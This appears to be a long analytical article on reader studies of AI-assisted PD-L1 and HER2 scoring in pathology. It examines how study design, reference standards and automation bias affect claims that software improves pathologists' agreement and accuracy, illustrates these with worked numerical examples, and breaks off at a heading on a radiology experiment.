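Pathologists can score PD-L1 and HER2 slides without software, so researchers can measure how an AI score changes what they report. They usually run reader studies, in which several pathologists score the same slides with and without the AI. In these studies, pathologists usually agree with each other more when they have the AI score. Many studies don't test whether the scores also become more accurate, which is harder to establish.

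An early study, *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction* (Frei, Oberson and colleagues, 2023), tested whether AI assistance makes pathologists agree. At a Swiss national slide seminar, 69 pathologists estimated the share of tumor cells in 10 image regions from colorectal cancers. They then repeated the estimates with an overlay marking the tumor cells and the software's percentage beside it. Experts had counted the cells by hand to provide the correct answers.

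With the software, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) rose from 0.80 to 0.93, and the standard deviation of the estimates around the counted values fell from 9.9 to 5.8 percentage points. The task shares a difficulty with PD-L1 scoring, estimating a percentage of cells by eye, though it was not a companion diagnostic score. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded the work.

The pathologists did become more accurate, but only because the software's percentages were close to the counts. If those percentages had been exactly right, each pathologist could have achieved the same improvement by moving about 40% of the way toward them, without looking at the cells again. Frei and colleagues report that the benefit persisted when the software was slightly off, but this is little evidence of what would happen with large errors. The assisted estimate also always came second, at the same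 event, so familiarity with the regions may have helped. The confidence intervals for the two ICCs overlap (0.65–0.93 and 0.86–0.98) because there were only 10 regions, despite the large number of pathologists.

### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose five pathologists read a PD-L1 slide with a true TPS of 45%. The cut-off is 50%, so the patient is ineligible. The AI wrongly scores the slide at 60%, and each pathologist moves their own estimate halfway to that score.

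| Pathologist | Independent read | Eligible? | Assisted read | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | No | 49% | No |
| B | 42% | No | 51% | Yes |
| C | 46% | No | 53% | Yes |
| D | 50% | Yes | 55% | Yes |
| E | 54% | Yes | 57% | Yes |

With AI assistance, the gap between the five pathologists' highest and lowest reads shrinks from 16 points to 8, and the number of pairs who agree about eligibility rises from 4 of 10 to 6 of 10. Researchers who measured only agreement would call this a success, even though the number of pathologists who are right falls from three to one. The average read also moves from 46% to 53%, so pooling all five reads no longer gives the right answer either.

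If the software had correctly given 45%, the gap would also have shrunk to 8 points, and all five pathologists would have been right. The narrower gap therefore shows only that the pathologists moved toward the AI score. Agreement about eligibility doesn't show that they are right either. With an AI score of 70%, the five assisted reads would run from 54% to 62%, so all 10 pairs would agree and every pathologist would be wrong.

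Pathologists may well resist an AI score that is far from their own. Researchers can test this by showing them deliberately wrong scores, but not with an ordinary reader study, which includes only the errors the software happens to make.

### Designing a reader study

A sound design has these features:

1. Every pathologist scores every slide twice on a screen, once with the AI score and once without.
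2. Half of the pathologists, chosen at random, start with the AI. The others start without it.
3. Several weeks pass between the two rounds. This interval is the washout period.
4. Many of the slides are close to a cut-off, and none of them helped to train the software.
5. People who take no other part in the study set the reference standard, without seeing the AI scores.
6. The investigators choose the main outcome in advance, and report agreement and accuracy separately for each cut-off.

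Both rounds take place on a screen because switching from a microscope can itself change agreement, as it did in the Virtuoso study.

The crossed order in the second step separates the effect of the software from the effect of practice. Suppose practice makes pathologists 4 points more accurate in the second round, and the software adds 6. If everyone starts unaided, the study will show a gain of 10 points. With crossed order, the half who start unaided appear to gain 10 and the half who start with the AI appear to gain 2, so the average is 6, which is the software's actual effect.

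Crossing the order means that some pathologists start with the AI, and they may remember its score when they later read the slide unaided. A washout period between the two readings gives them time to forget. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes a typical arrangement, in which eight French pathologists read with and without the AI in random order, waiting at least two weeks before switching. The two experts who had labeled the slides were not among the eight.

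The choice of slides can hide a large effect. Suppose pairs of pathologists agree on 98% of easy slides and 60% of slides near the cut-off, and the software raises agreement on the slides near the cut-off to 80%. If one slide in ten is near the cut-off, overall agreement rises only from 94% to 96%. If half are, it rises from 79% to 89%. A study with half its slides near the cut-off has a much better chance of detecting the effect, but its overall percentages don't describe routine work, so its report should also give results for easy and difficult slides separately.

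*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a worldwide course for 751 pathologists that used slides concentrated around the 1% and 50% cut-offs. Without software, the pathologists agreed 95.6% of the time at the 1% cut-off and 87.3% at 50%, a difference that one combined figure would have hidden.

Adding pathologists doesn't make up for a shortage of slides. If the true agreement between two readers is 80%, a study of 50 slides will typically measure it to within about 11 percentage points, and a study of 200 slides to within about 6. Having ten more pathologists read the same 50 slides would help less than adding slides, because they would all read the same few difficult cases.

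A study can also overstate the effect of AI if, to save time, it repeats only the slides on which pathologists disagreed, because some disagreements disappear on any second reading. *Artificial intelligence-assisted HER2 interpretation for breast cancers in a multi-laboratory study* used this design, with 35 laboratories and 53 samples. Suppose two pathologists disagree on 20 slides out of 100, reread those 20 without help and now agree on half of them. Their agreement has risen from 80% to 90% with no software involved. Rereading the other 80 slides might have produced new disagreements.

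### Choosing a reference standard

A study can measure accuracy only against a reference standard. Four kinds are in use, and none works for every test.

| Reference standard | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Panel consensus | HER2 grades and PD-L1 categories | Panel members can share the same habits |
| Manual cell counts | Percentages in small regions | Slow, and people still disagree about faint cells |
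| Molecular test | Strongly positive HER2 | Little use for separating HER2 scores of 0 and 1+ |
| Patient outcome | Checking whether a score predicts benefit | Needs many treated patients and years of follow-up |

Most studies use a panel of pathologists. In *Accuracy of human epidermal growth factor receptor 2 (HER2) immunohistochemistry scoring*, Wróbel, Vandenberghe and colleagues (2025) had three trained pathologists score 500 breast samples, chosen so that every HER2 grade was well represented. If each member of a three-person panel is right 85% of the time, the majority will be right 94% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but only 85% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

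A panel's rule for agreement can also be too strict. A study of Ibex's HER2 software accepted a score as correct when four of five breast specialists agreed on it, according to Targeted Oncology's *A New AI Tool Assists Pathologists in Assessing HER2 0 vs 1+*. This rule makes the reference more dependable, but a slide has no correct score if the specialists split three to two. If a study drops those slides, it loses many of the cases in which a pathologist most needs help.

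Counting cells avoids the error of estimating a percentage, but someone still has to decide which cells are positive. *Comparing deep learning and pathologist quantification of cell-level PD-L1 expression* measures how much pathologists disagree about single cells and uses the result as a benchmark for PD-L1 software. When the pathologists estimated the TPS, their kappa with one another was 0.54, and the software's kappa with them was 0.49. The slides came from several centers and used several stains, which may explain why both figures are low.

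For HER2, a molecular test can provide evidence independent of anyone's reading of the brown stain. *Artificial intelligence-detected HER2 strong-positive tumor proportion predicts FISH positivity and treatment response* compared software with FISH, a fluorescent version of the gene-copy test that laboratories use for 2+ tumors. On average, the software graded 19.2% of cells as 3+ in FISH-positive tumors, against 0.8% in FISH-negative ones. However, CAP Today's *Independent validation of a HER2-low–focused IHC scoring system* (2025) points out that in situ hybridization tests such as FISH don't apply at the low end of the scale, and that HER2-low has no reference standards or controls. The boundary between 0 and 1+ therefore rests mostly on expert opinion.

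The FISH study also shows why outcomes are seldom practical as a reference. Only 25 of its 191 patients received HER2-targeted treatment before surgery, and 10 of those had no invasive cancer left afterwards. Twenty-five patients are too few to tell whether assisted scores predict response better than unaided ones.

### When the panel shares the software's habits

Software learns from pathologists' scores, so it can reproduce their scoring habits. If the reference panel has the same habits, the software will look more accurate than it would against a panel without them.

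Suppose two panels score 100 faintly stained breast tumors as either 0 or 1+. Panel A is generous with faint staining and scores 60 as 1+. Panel B is stricter and gives a 1+ to only 40 of those 60. The software was trained on scores from pathologists like those on panel A, so it scores the same 60 tumors as 1+. Without the software, the study's readers score 50 tumors as 1+, including all of panel B's 40. With it, they adopt its 1+ score for all 60.

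| Reference standard | Readers' accuracy, unaided | Readers' accuracy, assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 90% | 100% |
| Panel B | 90% | 80% |

The same change in the readers' scores counts as a 10-point gain with one panel and a 10-point loss with the other. Adding members to panel A wouldn't solve this, because they might hold the same generous view.

In *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, Shamshoian and colleagues found that the measured accuracy of PathAI's HER2 software depended heavily on who was on the panel. The AIM-NASH studies raise a similar concern because their pathologists came from one company's network.

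The best remedy is a panel from institutions that had no part in training the software. An easier one is to recalculate the results with each panel member left out in turn. If the benefit of assistance disappears when one member is left out, the result reflects that person's opinion as much as the software.

### Assisted HER2 scoring

Some of the newest HER2 studies measured only agreement. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* (Solass, Desteffani and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists and three medical students scored 50 breast cancers unaided and, four weeks later, with software from Indica Labs, which employed some of the authors. The two pathologists' kappa for HER2 rose from 0.46 unaided to 1.00, or perfect agreement, with the software.

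That result is less impressive than it looks, because everyone read unaided first and practice may have contributed. The study also combined scores of 0 and 1+ into one category, so it didn't test agreement on the boundary between them, which is the one that matters for Enhertu. The software's category differed from the original clinical report on 7 of 49 slides, and nobody determined which was right. Solass and colleagues acknowledge that the readers may simply have anchored on the AI scores.

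*AI-Assisted HER2 Scoring in Breast Cancer*, by Deman, Rasic and colleagues, used a larger and more ordinary sample: 853 slides from a year's breast cancers at one center. Three expert pathologists and one non-expert scored the slides with and without commercial AI software. Disagreements between the pathologists and the software clustered around the 10% threshold that helps separate the HER2 grades. They were also more common in needle biopsies, samples with few tumor cells and patchy tumors.

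Two other studies allow a comparison of agreement with accuracy. *Evaluating accuracy and concordance of pathologists and the utility of AI assistance* (Haab, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is based on 728 images from six academic centers in different countries. Two experts per center agreed on the correct scores without AI, and two other pathologists scored each case with and without it. AstraZeneca, which sells Enhertu with Daiichi Sankyo, sponsored the study. The second study is the Ibex study, whose authors included company employees.

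| Study and categories | Agreement, unaided | Agreement, assisted | Accuracy, unaided | Accuracy, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solass and colleagues, pathologists only, 0 and 1+ combined | 71.4% | 100% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Deman and colleagues, four grades | 79.8% | 88.6% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Haab and colleagues, four grades | 73.5% | 86.4% | 77.6% | 81.4% |
| Haab and colleagues, with ultralow added | 65.6% | 80.6% | 70.4% | 74.7% |
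| Ibex study, all grades | 75.0% | 83.7% | 85.3% | 88.0% |
| Ibex study, 0 and 1+ only | 69.8% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 88.8% |

Accuracy rose in every row that includes it, so assistance probably helps with HER2 scoring. But agreement rose two to three and a half times as much as accuracy. Some of this extra rise is expected, because agreement depends on two people and both improved. The rest suggests that pathologists also came to share some of the software's mistakes.

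A rough calculation from Haab's four-grade figures supports this. It assumes that whenever two pathologists disagree, one of them is right. Unaided, they disagreed on 26.5% of cases and were right 77.6% of the time on average, so both gave the same wrong score in about 9% of cases. With the software, that share rises to about 12%, even though each pathologist makes fewer mistakes overall. With the ultralow category added, the share rises from about 12% without the software to 16% with it. Shared mistakes are harder to catch, because a laboratory that reviews only disagreements won't see them.

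The software alone was 80.3% accurate in the same study, so adding a pathologist raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Similarly, reads assisted by AIM-NASH were barely closer to the reference than AIM-NASH's own scores.

Shamshoian and colleagues ran the best-designed HER2 study. Twenty pathologists scored 200 cases with and without AI assistance, in crossed order with a three-week washout, and a separate panel of five set the reference scores. Assistance improved agreement overall and at both the 0/1+ and 1+/2+ boundaries. It also significantly increased positive percent agreement with the panel at both boundaries, so the pathologists found more of the tumors that the panel had scored above each boundary. Scoring every slide one grade higher would also increase positive percent agreement, so negative percent agreement matters just as much.

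### The ultralow category

Assistance seems to help most at the boundary between no staining and almost none. In Haab's study, pathologists separated the two correctly 68.6% of the time unaided and 77.9% with the software. They also classified 40% more cases as ultralow when they used it.

Those extra cases deserve some caution because, in principle, one cell that the software wrongly marks as stained could move a tumor of 10,000 cells from unstained to ultralow. Deman and colleagues found that hardly any of the tumors their software scored 0 were completely free of positive staining. They interpret this as evidence that HER2 expression is a continuum, which is plausible, but it could also mean that sensitive software nearly always marks some cells as stained. More ultralow results make more patients eligible for the sponsor's drug, so a study without drug company funding would be particularly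 useful.

A larger study of low HER2 scores enrolled 105 pathologists from 10 countries, who each scored 20 cases in three exams and had AI only in the last. According to Moffitt Cancer Center's *AI Improves Accuracy in Identifying HER2-Low, Ultralow Breast Cancers*, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 95.0%, and a measure of agreement rose from 0.494 to 0.732. But HealthDay's *AI Training Improves Accuracy of HER2 Immunohistochemistry Scoring* (2025) reports that the pathologists also attended a lecture on HER2 scoring after the first exam. Comparing the first exam with the last therefore mixes the effects of the lecture, practice and software. AstraZeneca funded this study too, according to AJMC's *AI Can Boost Accuracy When Classifying HER2-Low, HER2-Ultralow Breast Cancers, Findings Show*.

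### When assistance didn't help

AI assistance doesn't always make pathologists agree more with one another. In *Determining HER2 Status by Artificial Intelligence*, three pathologists scored biopsies of primary breast cancers, and their kappa with one another was 0.77 unaided and 0.74 with the software. The difference is well within the range of chance, but it is not an improvement. Their agreement with the software rose from 71.6% to 80.6%. Pathologists can move toward the AI scores without agreeing more with one another if each of them follows the software on different slides.

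The software's reliability in that study was also doubtful. Its kappa with the reference standard was only 0.59, and the greatest discrepancies between pathologists and software were on slides with a reference score of 0. But the reference standard was the pathologists' own consensus, which favors their unaided reads over the software, so the study can't show whether assistance made them less accurate.

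A good average can also mask losses, as the AIM-NASH fibrosis results and the Virtuoso HER2 readings suggest. A reader study should therefore report, for each grade, how many scores changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Sixty corrections and 50 new errors give the same net gain as 10 corrections and no new errors, but in the first case 50 patients who had been scored correctly are now scored wrongly.

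### The shortage of PD-L1 studies

No reader studies from 2025 or 2026 appear to compare assisted with unaided PD-L1 scoring. Recent papers mostly compare AI scores with those of pathologists who haven't seen them, which shows how often the two differ but not what pathologists do when they see the AI score.

The main evidence on assisted PD-L1 scoring is still Lunit's 2022 trial, which measured agreement but not accuracy. Its design also favors the software, because the pathologists took a second look only when their grade differed from the AI's. Changing a grade could therefore create agreement with the software but could not remove it. The pathologists did not recheck cases where they and the software had made the same mistake.

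The HER2 results may not transfer to PD-L1, either. A pathologist who accepts the software's HER2 grade agrees with it completely. PD-L1 is scored as a percentage, so a pathologist can move part of the way towards the software's score, as in the example with five readers, and a change of a few points matters only near a cut-off. A fairly modest crossed study with plenty of slides between 40% and 60% would show directly whether the results transfer.

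### Different products on the same slides

Most reader studies test a single product, so their results don't show what happens when laboratories buy different ones. The largest comparison comes from the Digital PATH Project, run by the US organization Friends of Cancer Research. Ten independently developed AI models scored more than 1,000 HER2 samples from 733 breast cancer patients, without any pathologist reviewing the results. The figures below come from the organization's *Evaluating AI Agreement in HER2 Assessment Using Whole-Slide Imaging*.

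| Distinction | Agreement between models |
|---|---|
| All four grades | 65% |
| 3+ or anything lower | More than 97% |
| 0 or anything higher | About 86% |
| 0 or 1+, against 2+ or 3+ | About 80% |

The 97% agreement is partly due to the many tumors that no model scored 3+. *HER2 Scoring Interpretation Concordance Across Computational Pathology Models*, in ASCO AI in Oncology, gives a stricter calculation that counts only slides that at least one model placed in a given grade. On that basis, agreement was 88% for 3+ and 60% for 1+. The models therefore disagree more at the low end of the scale, as pathologists do.

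The project used no reference standard, so it measured only agreement and can't show which model was best. A pathologist looked again at about 50 slides with large disagreements, including some that one model had scored 0 and another 3+. Many of the 50 had borderline or patchy staining. Friends of Cancer Research also links large disagreements to poor stains and blurred or damaged areas, which a reviewing pathologist could have noticed.

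AI products for PD-L1 scoring can differ widely in how closely they match pathologists. *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms* tested two products on 51 lung cancers and compared their scores with the median score of six pathologists. Across the three treatment categories, one product reached a kappa of 0.55 and the other only 0.16, while the pathologists reached 0.66 with one another. Using the weaker product might still make a laboratory's pathologists agree more with one another.

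Assistance could even reduce agreement between laboratories. For example, two laboratories might each have five pathologists who, unaided, would read the earlier slide at 38%, 42%, 46%, 50% and 54%. One laboratory's software gives 60% and the other's gives 40%, and each pathologist again moves halfway toward the software's score.

| Pathologists compared | Pairs that agree on eligibility, unaided | Pairs that agree, assisted |
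|---|---|---|
| Within the laboratory whose software gives 60% | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Within the laboratory whose software gives 40% | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| One from each laboratory | 13 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

Each laboratory would find that its own pathologists had become more consistent, but the patient's eligibility would now depend mostly on which laboratory received the biopsy. Neither laboratory could discover this from its own records. They would have to exchange slides and compare their final scores.

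## Measuring how often pathologists correct wrong AI scores

A laboratory that relies on pathologist review needs to know how often pathologists change wrong AI scores. To measure this, a study has to pick out the slides that the software scored wrongly and look at what pathologists did with them. Average accuracy isn't enough, because if the software is right on 95% of slides, assisted reads can easily be more accurate than independent reads even if pathologists accept every one of its mistakes.

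### Four measures

The table sorts 1,000 invented reads by whether the AI score, the pathologist's independent read and the final score were right. A score counts as right if it falls on the same side of the cut-off as the reference standard.

| AI score | Independent read | Reads | Final score right | Final score wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 2 | 18 |
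| Right | Right | 780 | 770 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 922 | 78 |

- The correction rate is the share of wrong AI scores that end in a right final score. Here it is (60 + 2) ÷ 100, or 62%.
- The abandonment rate is how often a pathologist who was right gives way to an AI score that is wrong, here 20 ÷ 80, or 25%.
- The rejection rate is the share of right AI scores that end in a wrong final score, here (10 + 30) ÷ 900, or 4%.

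In this example, the software raises accuracy from 86% to 92%, but when its score conflicts with a pathologist's correct judgment, the pathologist gives up that judgment 25% of the time. Those 20 reads are only 2% of all reads, so a study that uses all reads as the denominator can make the problem look small.

The correction rate and the rejection rate should be considered together, because a pathologist who ignores the software can't be misled by it but also never benefits from it. In the table, that pathologist would lose the improvement on the 90 reads that the software put right.

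The fourth measure, the weight of advice, applies to percentages such as the TPS:

Weight of advice = (final score − own estimate) ÷ (AI score − own estimate)

If a pathologist's own estimate is 20%, the AI score is 40% and the final score is 30%, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI score, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist kept their own estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the AI score. The weight is negative if they moved away from the AI score. It is undefined when the estimate and the AI score are equal, and can be unusually large when they are close. For example, a pathologist who starts at 48%, sees an AI score of 50% and reports 54% has a weight of 3.

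If the software and the pathologist are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the pathologist does best by moving halfway toward the software's score, so a high weight isn't a mistake in itself. It is dangerous if it stays high when the software is wrong.

### An experiment with 28 pathology professionals

A group based mainly in Germany ran the most detailed pathology experiment on this question. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues published the first results in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues added an analysis of anchoring in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

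The participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other staff member, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. As in the Swiss study by Frei and colleagues, the task resembles PD-L1 scoring but doesn't produce a companion diagnostic score. The patches showed tissue stained only with general-purpose dyes and came from three public collections of breast and colorectal cancer images, one from the Swiss study.

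All the errors came from a real model, which the group had trained on only one of the three collections. Its percentages were accurate on about half the patches and substantially too high or too low on the rest. The screen showed the model's percentage, one cell it had confidently classified as tumor and one it had confidently classified as normal. Participants could also switch on colored dots marking every cell the model had detected.

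Half of the patches in each round had a 10-second countdown, which the group based on the average time of the fastest person in a pilot test. The image blurred as the time ran down, but participants could still enter an estimate afterwards. The table shows how far, on average, the estimates were from the correct percentages.

| | Unaided | With the AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.55 points | 11.74 points |
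| 10-second limit | 15.29 points | 12.23 points |

The AI therefore made estimates more accurate overall. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was above or below 25%, because direct DNA sequencing needs about that share of tumor cells. In 67 of the 560 assisted reads, the participant switched to the AI's side of 25% after being on the other side when unaided. The switch was right in 29 of these reads and wrong in 38.

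Harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, 38 to 29, even though the average error fell. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the counts leave out any switches away from the AI. Still, a companion diagnostic uses a cut-off to turn a percentage into a yes or no, so studies of these tests should report switches across the cut-off as well as the average error.

### What the 7% figure means

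Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 assisted reads. The 560 include reads in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow, and reads in which the participant was wrong from the start, so there was no correct judgment to abandon. The abandonment rate, measured only over reads in which the AI was wrong and the participant was initially right, must therefore be higher than 7%.

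The exact abandonment rate depends on how many of the 20 patches the AI put on the wrong side of 25%, which the papers don't report. Each patch had 28 assisted reads, so 38 harmful switches require at least two misclassified patches. The model was substantially wrong on about half the patches, so the number misclassified is unlikely to be much above ten. The table shows the abandonment rate for some possible numbers.

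| Patches the AI put on the wrong side | Assisted reads of those patches | Abandonment rate if all the unaided reads were right | If 80% of them were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 68% | 85% |
| 4 | 112 | 34% | 42% |
| 6 | 168 | 23% | 28% |
| 10 | 280 | 14% | 17% |

The rate is therefore probably at least 14%, twice the published figure, and could be several times that. Rosbach and colleagues also report that in 234 reads the AI was further from the truth than the participant's own estimate had been. Using 234 as a rough denominator for the 38 gives 16%, although being further from the truth isn't quite the same as being on the wrong side of 25%. The group has published the patch details and the participants' answers, so anyone can use them to calculate the exact rate.

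The same problem affects Rosbach and colleagues' more reassuring conclusion that pathologists were largely unwilling to adopt AI estimates that contradicted their own. They base this on pathologists having done so in only 67 of 560 reads, but the AI can't have contradicted them in all 560. If it did so in 150, they adopted its estimate 45% of the time, which is too often to call them largely unwilling.

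The group also notes that 7% is within the 6% to 11% range found by studies in other medical specialties, and takes this as a sign that the effect is robust. But a rate calculated over all reads depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong. With a more accurate model, the same participants could have accepted wrong advice just as readily, and the rate could have been 2%.

Some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. People change their estimates when they read the same image again, and the experiment did not include a second unaided read to measure how often. In Cooper and colleagues' PD-L1 study, pathologists changed about one call in ten on a second reading without software. Suppose the AI put six patches on the wrong side and 134 of the unaided reads of those patches were right. If a tenth of those 134 would have changed anyway, that would account for about 13 of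 the 38 switches and lower the abandonment rate from 28% to 19%.

The published answers may allow a partial check. When the AI and the participant's first answer were both right, a switch to the wrong side can't result from following the AI. The frequency of those switches would give an estimate of the rereading noise, though probably one that is too low, because seeing the AI agree may keep participants from changing their answers. A better design would have some participants read the patches twice without the AI.

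Later accounts have made the figure sound more alarming and more precise than it is. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, describes it as 7 of every 100 cases in which the pathologist had first been right, which is the wrong denominator. Casu also says it represents "real patients receiving wrong answers", but the participants were estimating percentages on archived image patches, and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. Casu is chief medical officer of a company that sells AI software for pathology.

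### How strongly the AI estimate pulled

Counting threshold crossings misses participants who move a long way toward the AI's estimate without crossing the threshold. Rosbach and colleagues therefore modeled each assisted estimate as a weighted sum of the participant's own earlier estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.55 for the participant's estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. By comparison, people typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice, according to research the group cites.

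Participants gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than they had been, and 0.30 when it was further away. They therefore seem to have discounted bad advice but not ignored it completely.

The next table applies two of these weights to PD-L1. It shows how high a wrong AI score would have to be to raise a pathologist's score from correctly below the 50% cut-off to 50%.

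| Pathologist's own estimate | AI score needed at a weight of 0.44 | At a weight of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 53% | 55% |
| 45% | 56% | 62% |
| 40% | 63% | 73% |
| 30% | 75% | 97% |

If the weights carry over, an error of 10 or 15 points would rarely change the result for a patient at 30% but often would for a patient at 45%. A laboratory checking whether its review works should therefore look mainly at slides near the cut-off.

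The weights may be too high because the true percentage influences both the AI estimate and the participant's second reading. The two will therefore resemble each other even if the participant never looks at the AI estimate. Suppose the true percentages vary across patches with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the AI estimate and each human reading have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. The model would then give the AI a weight of 0.42 for a participant who ignored it. People repeat some of their errors on the same image, which shrinks this effect. If half of the variance in a participant's errors is the same in both readings, the false weight drops to 0.21. Some of the 0.44 is therefore probably real influence, but the experiment can't show how much.

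The unaided estimates were also two weeks old, and participants had probably forgotten most of them. On the second reading, they saw the AI's number first, much as in the side-by-side arrangement. A pathologist who has just entered an independent read may be less willing to change it, so these weights might not apply when the pathologist scores first.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

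With the 10-second limit, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 reads in each condition, but the estimates in those reads were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with only 19 reads in each group and a wide spread of errors, the difference in average error could easily be due to chance.

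For the remaining comparisons, the group used a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the participant's estimate moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance between the final estimate and the AI's. The average rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

This version ignores the direction of the change. A participant who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and changes to 10% gets a score of 0.25, despite moving away from the AI. Random variation between readings therefore looks like reliance. If a participant ignores the AI and the second reading differs from the first by 5 points up or down, the average score is 0.21, and with a 10-point difference it is 0.38. People in a hurry probably make noisier estimates, so part of the increase under time pressure may not be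 reliance.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The researchers sorted participants into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, and the reliance score fell by 0.06 with each step up. Experience would protect against wrong advice, but it could also lead pathologists to reject good advice, and the analysis doesn't separate the two effects. Only two participants were in the lowest band.

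Participants who were surer of their unaided estimate relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale. Those who were surer of their assisted estimate had relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. Adopting the AI estimate may have made them surer, so the second result doesn't show that confidence causes reliance. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a pathologist who is confident in an assisted read reached it independently.

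### When the AI confirms a mistake

A wrong AI score can overturn a pathologist's correct judgment, but it can also reinforce one that is already wrong, which researchers call false confirmation. Suppose a slide's true TPS is 44%, and both the pathologist and the software mistake stain inside the cells for membrane stain. The pathologist estimates 52%, the software reports 54%, and the patient wrongly becomes eligible, with no disagreement to prompt a second look.

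In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues looked for this effect in the same experiment. They counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than 5 points from the truth. They then compared two groups of reads in which the participant's estimate was wrong. In 78 reads, the AI was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the participant's estimate. In 139 reads, the AI was further from the participant's estimate.

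| | AI close to the participant's wrong estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the participant's own estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the AI estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Confidence in the assisted read (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that participants gave more weight to advice that supported their own mistake. The evidence for this is weak, because the two AI weights differ by 0.17 with a standard error of 0.18. When two numbers are always within 15 points of each other, it is hard to determine statistically which one a person followed.

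The analysis also kept only the reads in which the assisted estimate was wrong too. This excluded reads in which the pathologist started with a mistake, saw the AI repeat it and still got the right answer. The analysis can therefore describe the reads in which the error remained, but it can't show how often false confirmation happens.

The result for confidence is easier to believe. Participants were more confident in wrong answers when the AI had given a similar answer. It is reasonable to be more confident when a second opinion agrees, if the two opinions don't share a cause of error, but software trained on pathologists' scores often makes errors for the same reasons pathologists do.

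Time pressure seemed to weaken false confirmation, contrary to what the group expected, but a simpler explanation fits the numbers equally well. The coefficient behind this finding, which fell from 0.65 to 0.56, can be read as the share of the original gap between participant and AI that remained at the end. A smaller share would mean only that participants moved further toward the AI when hurried, which the other analysis had already suggested.

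### Correction rates from two other pathology studies

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, a study of eight French pathologists and 115 biopsies of the larynx, provides the data to calculate how often pathologists corrected the software when it missed invasive cancer. Cancer was present on 39 of the slides, and the software missed it on six. The pathologists read those six slides 48 times with the software and missed the cancer 19 times, so they corrected the software in 29 of 48 readings, or 60%.

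In five of the 19 misses, the pathologist had found the cancer when reading unaided. At most 34 of the 48 unaided reads were right, counting these five and the 29 cases where the pathologist was right with the software. The abandonment rate was therefore at least 5 in 34, or about 15%. The pathologists also rejected a correct AI result in about 6% of their reads of the other 33 slides, usually by calling a cancer high-grade dysplasia, the stage before it. Overall, the software still helped, reducing missed cancers from 54 to 35.

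Six slides are too few for a precise rate. The software had marked all six results as low confidence, but the less experienced pathologists still followed some of them, and two accepted a result of mild or no abnormality. Two head and neck specialists also missed cancers, but they reported high-grade dysplasia, which is a less dangerous mistake.

The other 14 misses are harder to interpret, because the pathologists had missed the same cancers without the software. The six slides had crushed tissue, awkwardly angled cuts or cancer hidden beneath a normal surface, which are difficult for both people and software. When a study uses only the software's own errors, a low correction rate may reflect difficult slides as much as misplaced trust in the software.

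Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, compared pathologists' accuracy with and without software on the same slides. Eleven pathologists distinguished two kinds of liver cancer on 80 slides. In a crossover design, each pathologist read every slide once with the software and once without it, at least two weeks apart. Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 89.8% unaided to 91.4% assisted.

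That small change was the net result of two large ones in opposite directions. Compared with unaided reading, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 4.3 times as high when the software was right and about a quarter as high when it was wrong. A pathologist who would get 80% of such slides right unaided would get about 95% right with correct software output and about 50% with incorrect output. The effect appeared at every level of experience. Random variation between readings of the same slide can't explain it, because that variation would be just as likely to affect the unaided reads.

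Other reports are less specific. *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology*, a review, mentions a prostate biopsy study in which pathologists changed a few correct readings to wrong ones after seeing a wrong AI result. Another review, *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, cites a small study in which pathologists were willing to trust the AI whether or not it was accurate. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which experts failed to reject a significant number of false labels planted on images of dividing cells.

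### A radiology experiment with planted errors

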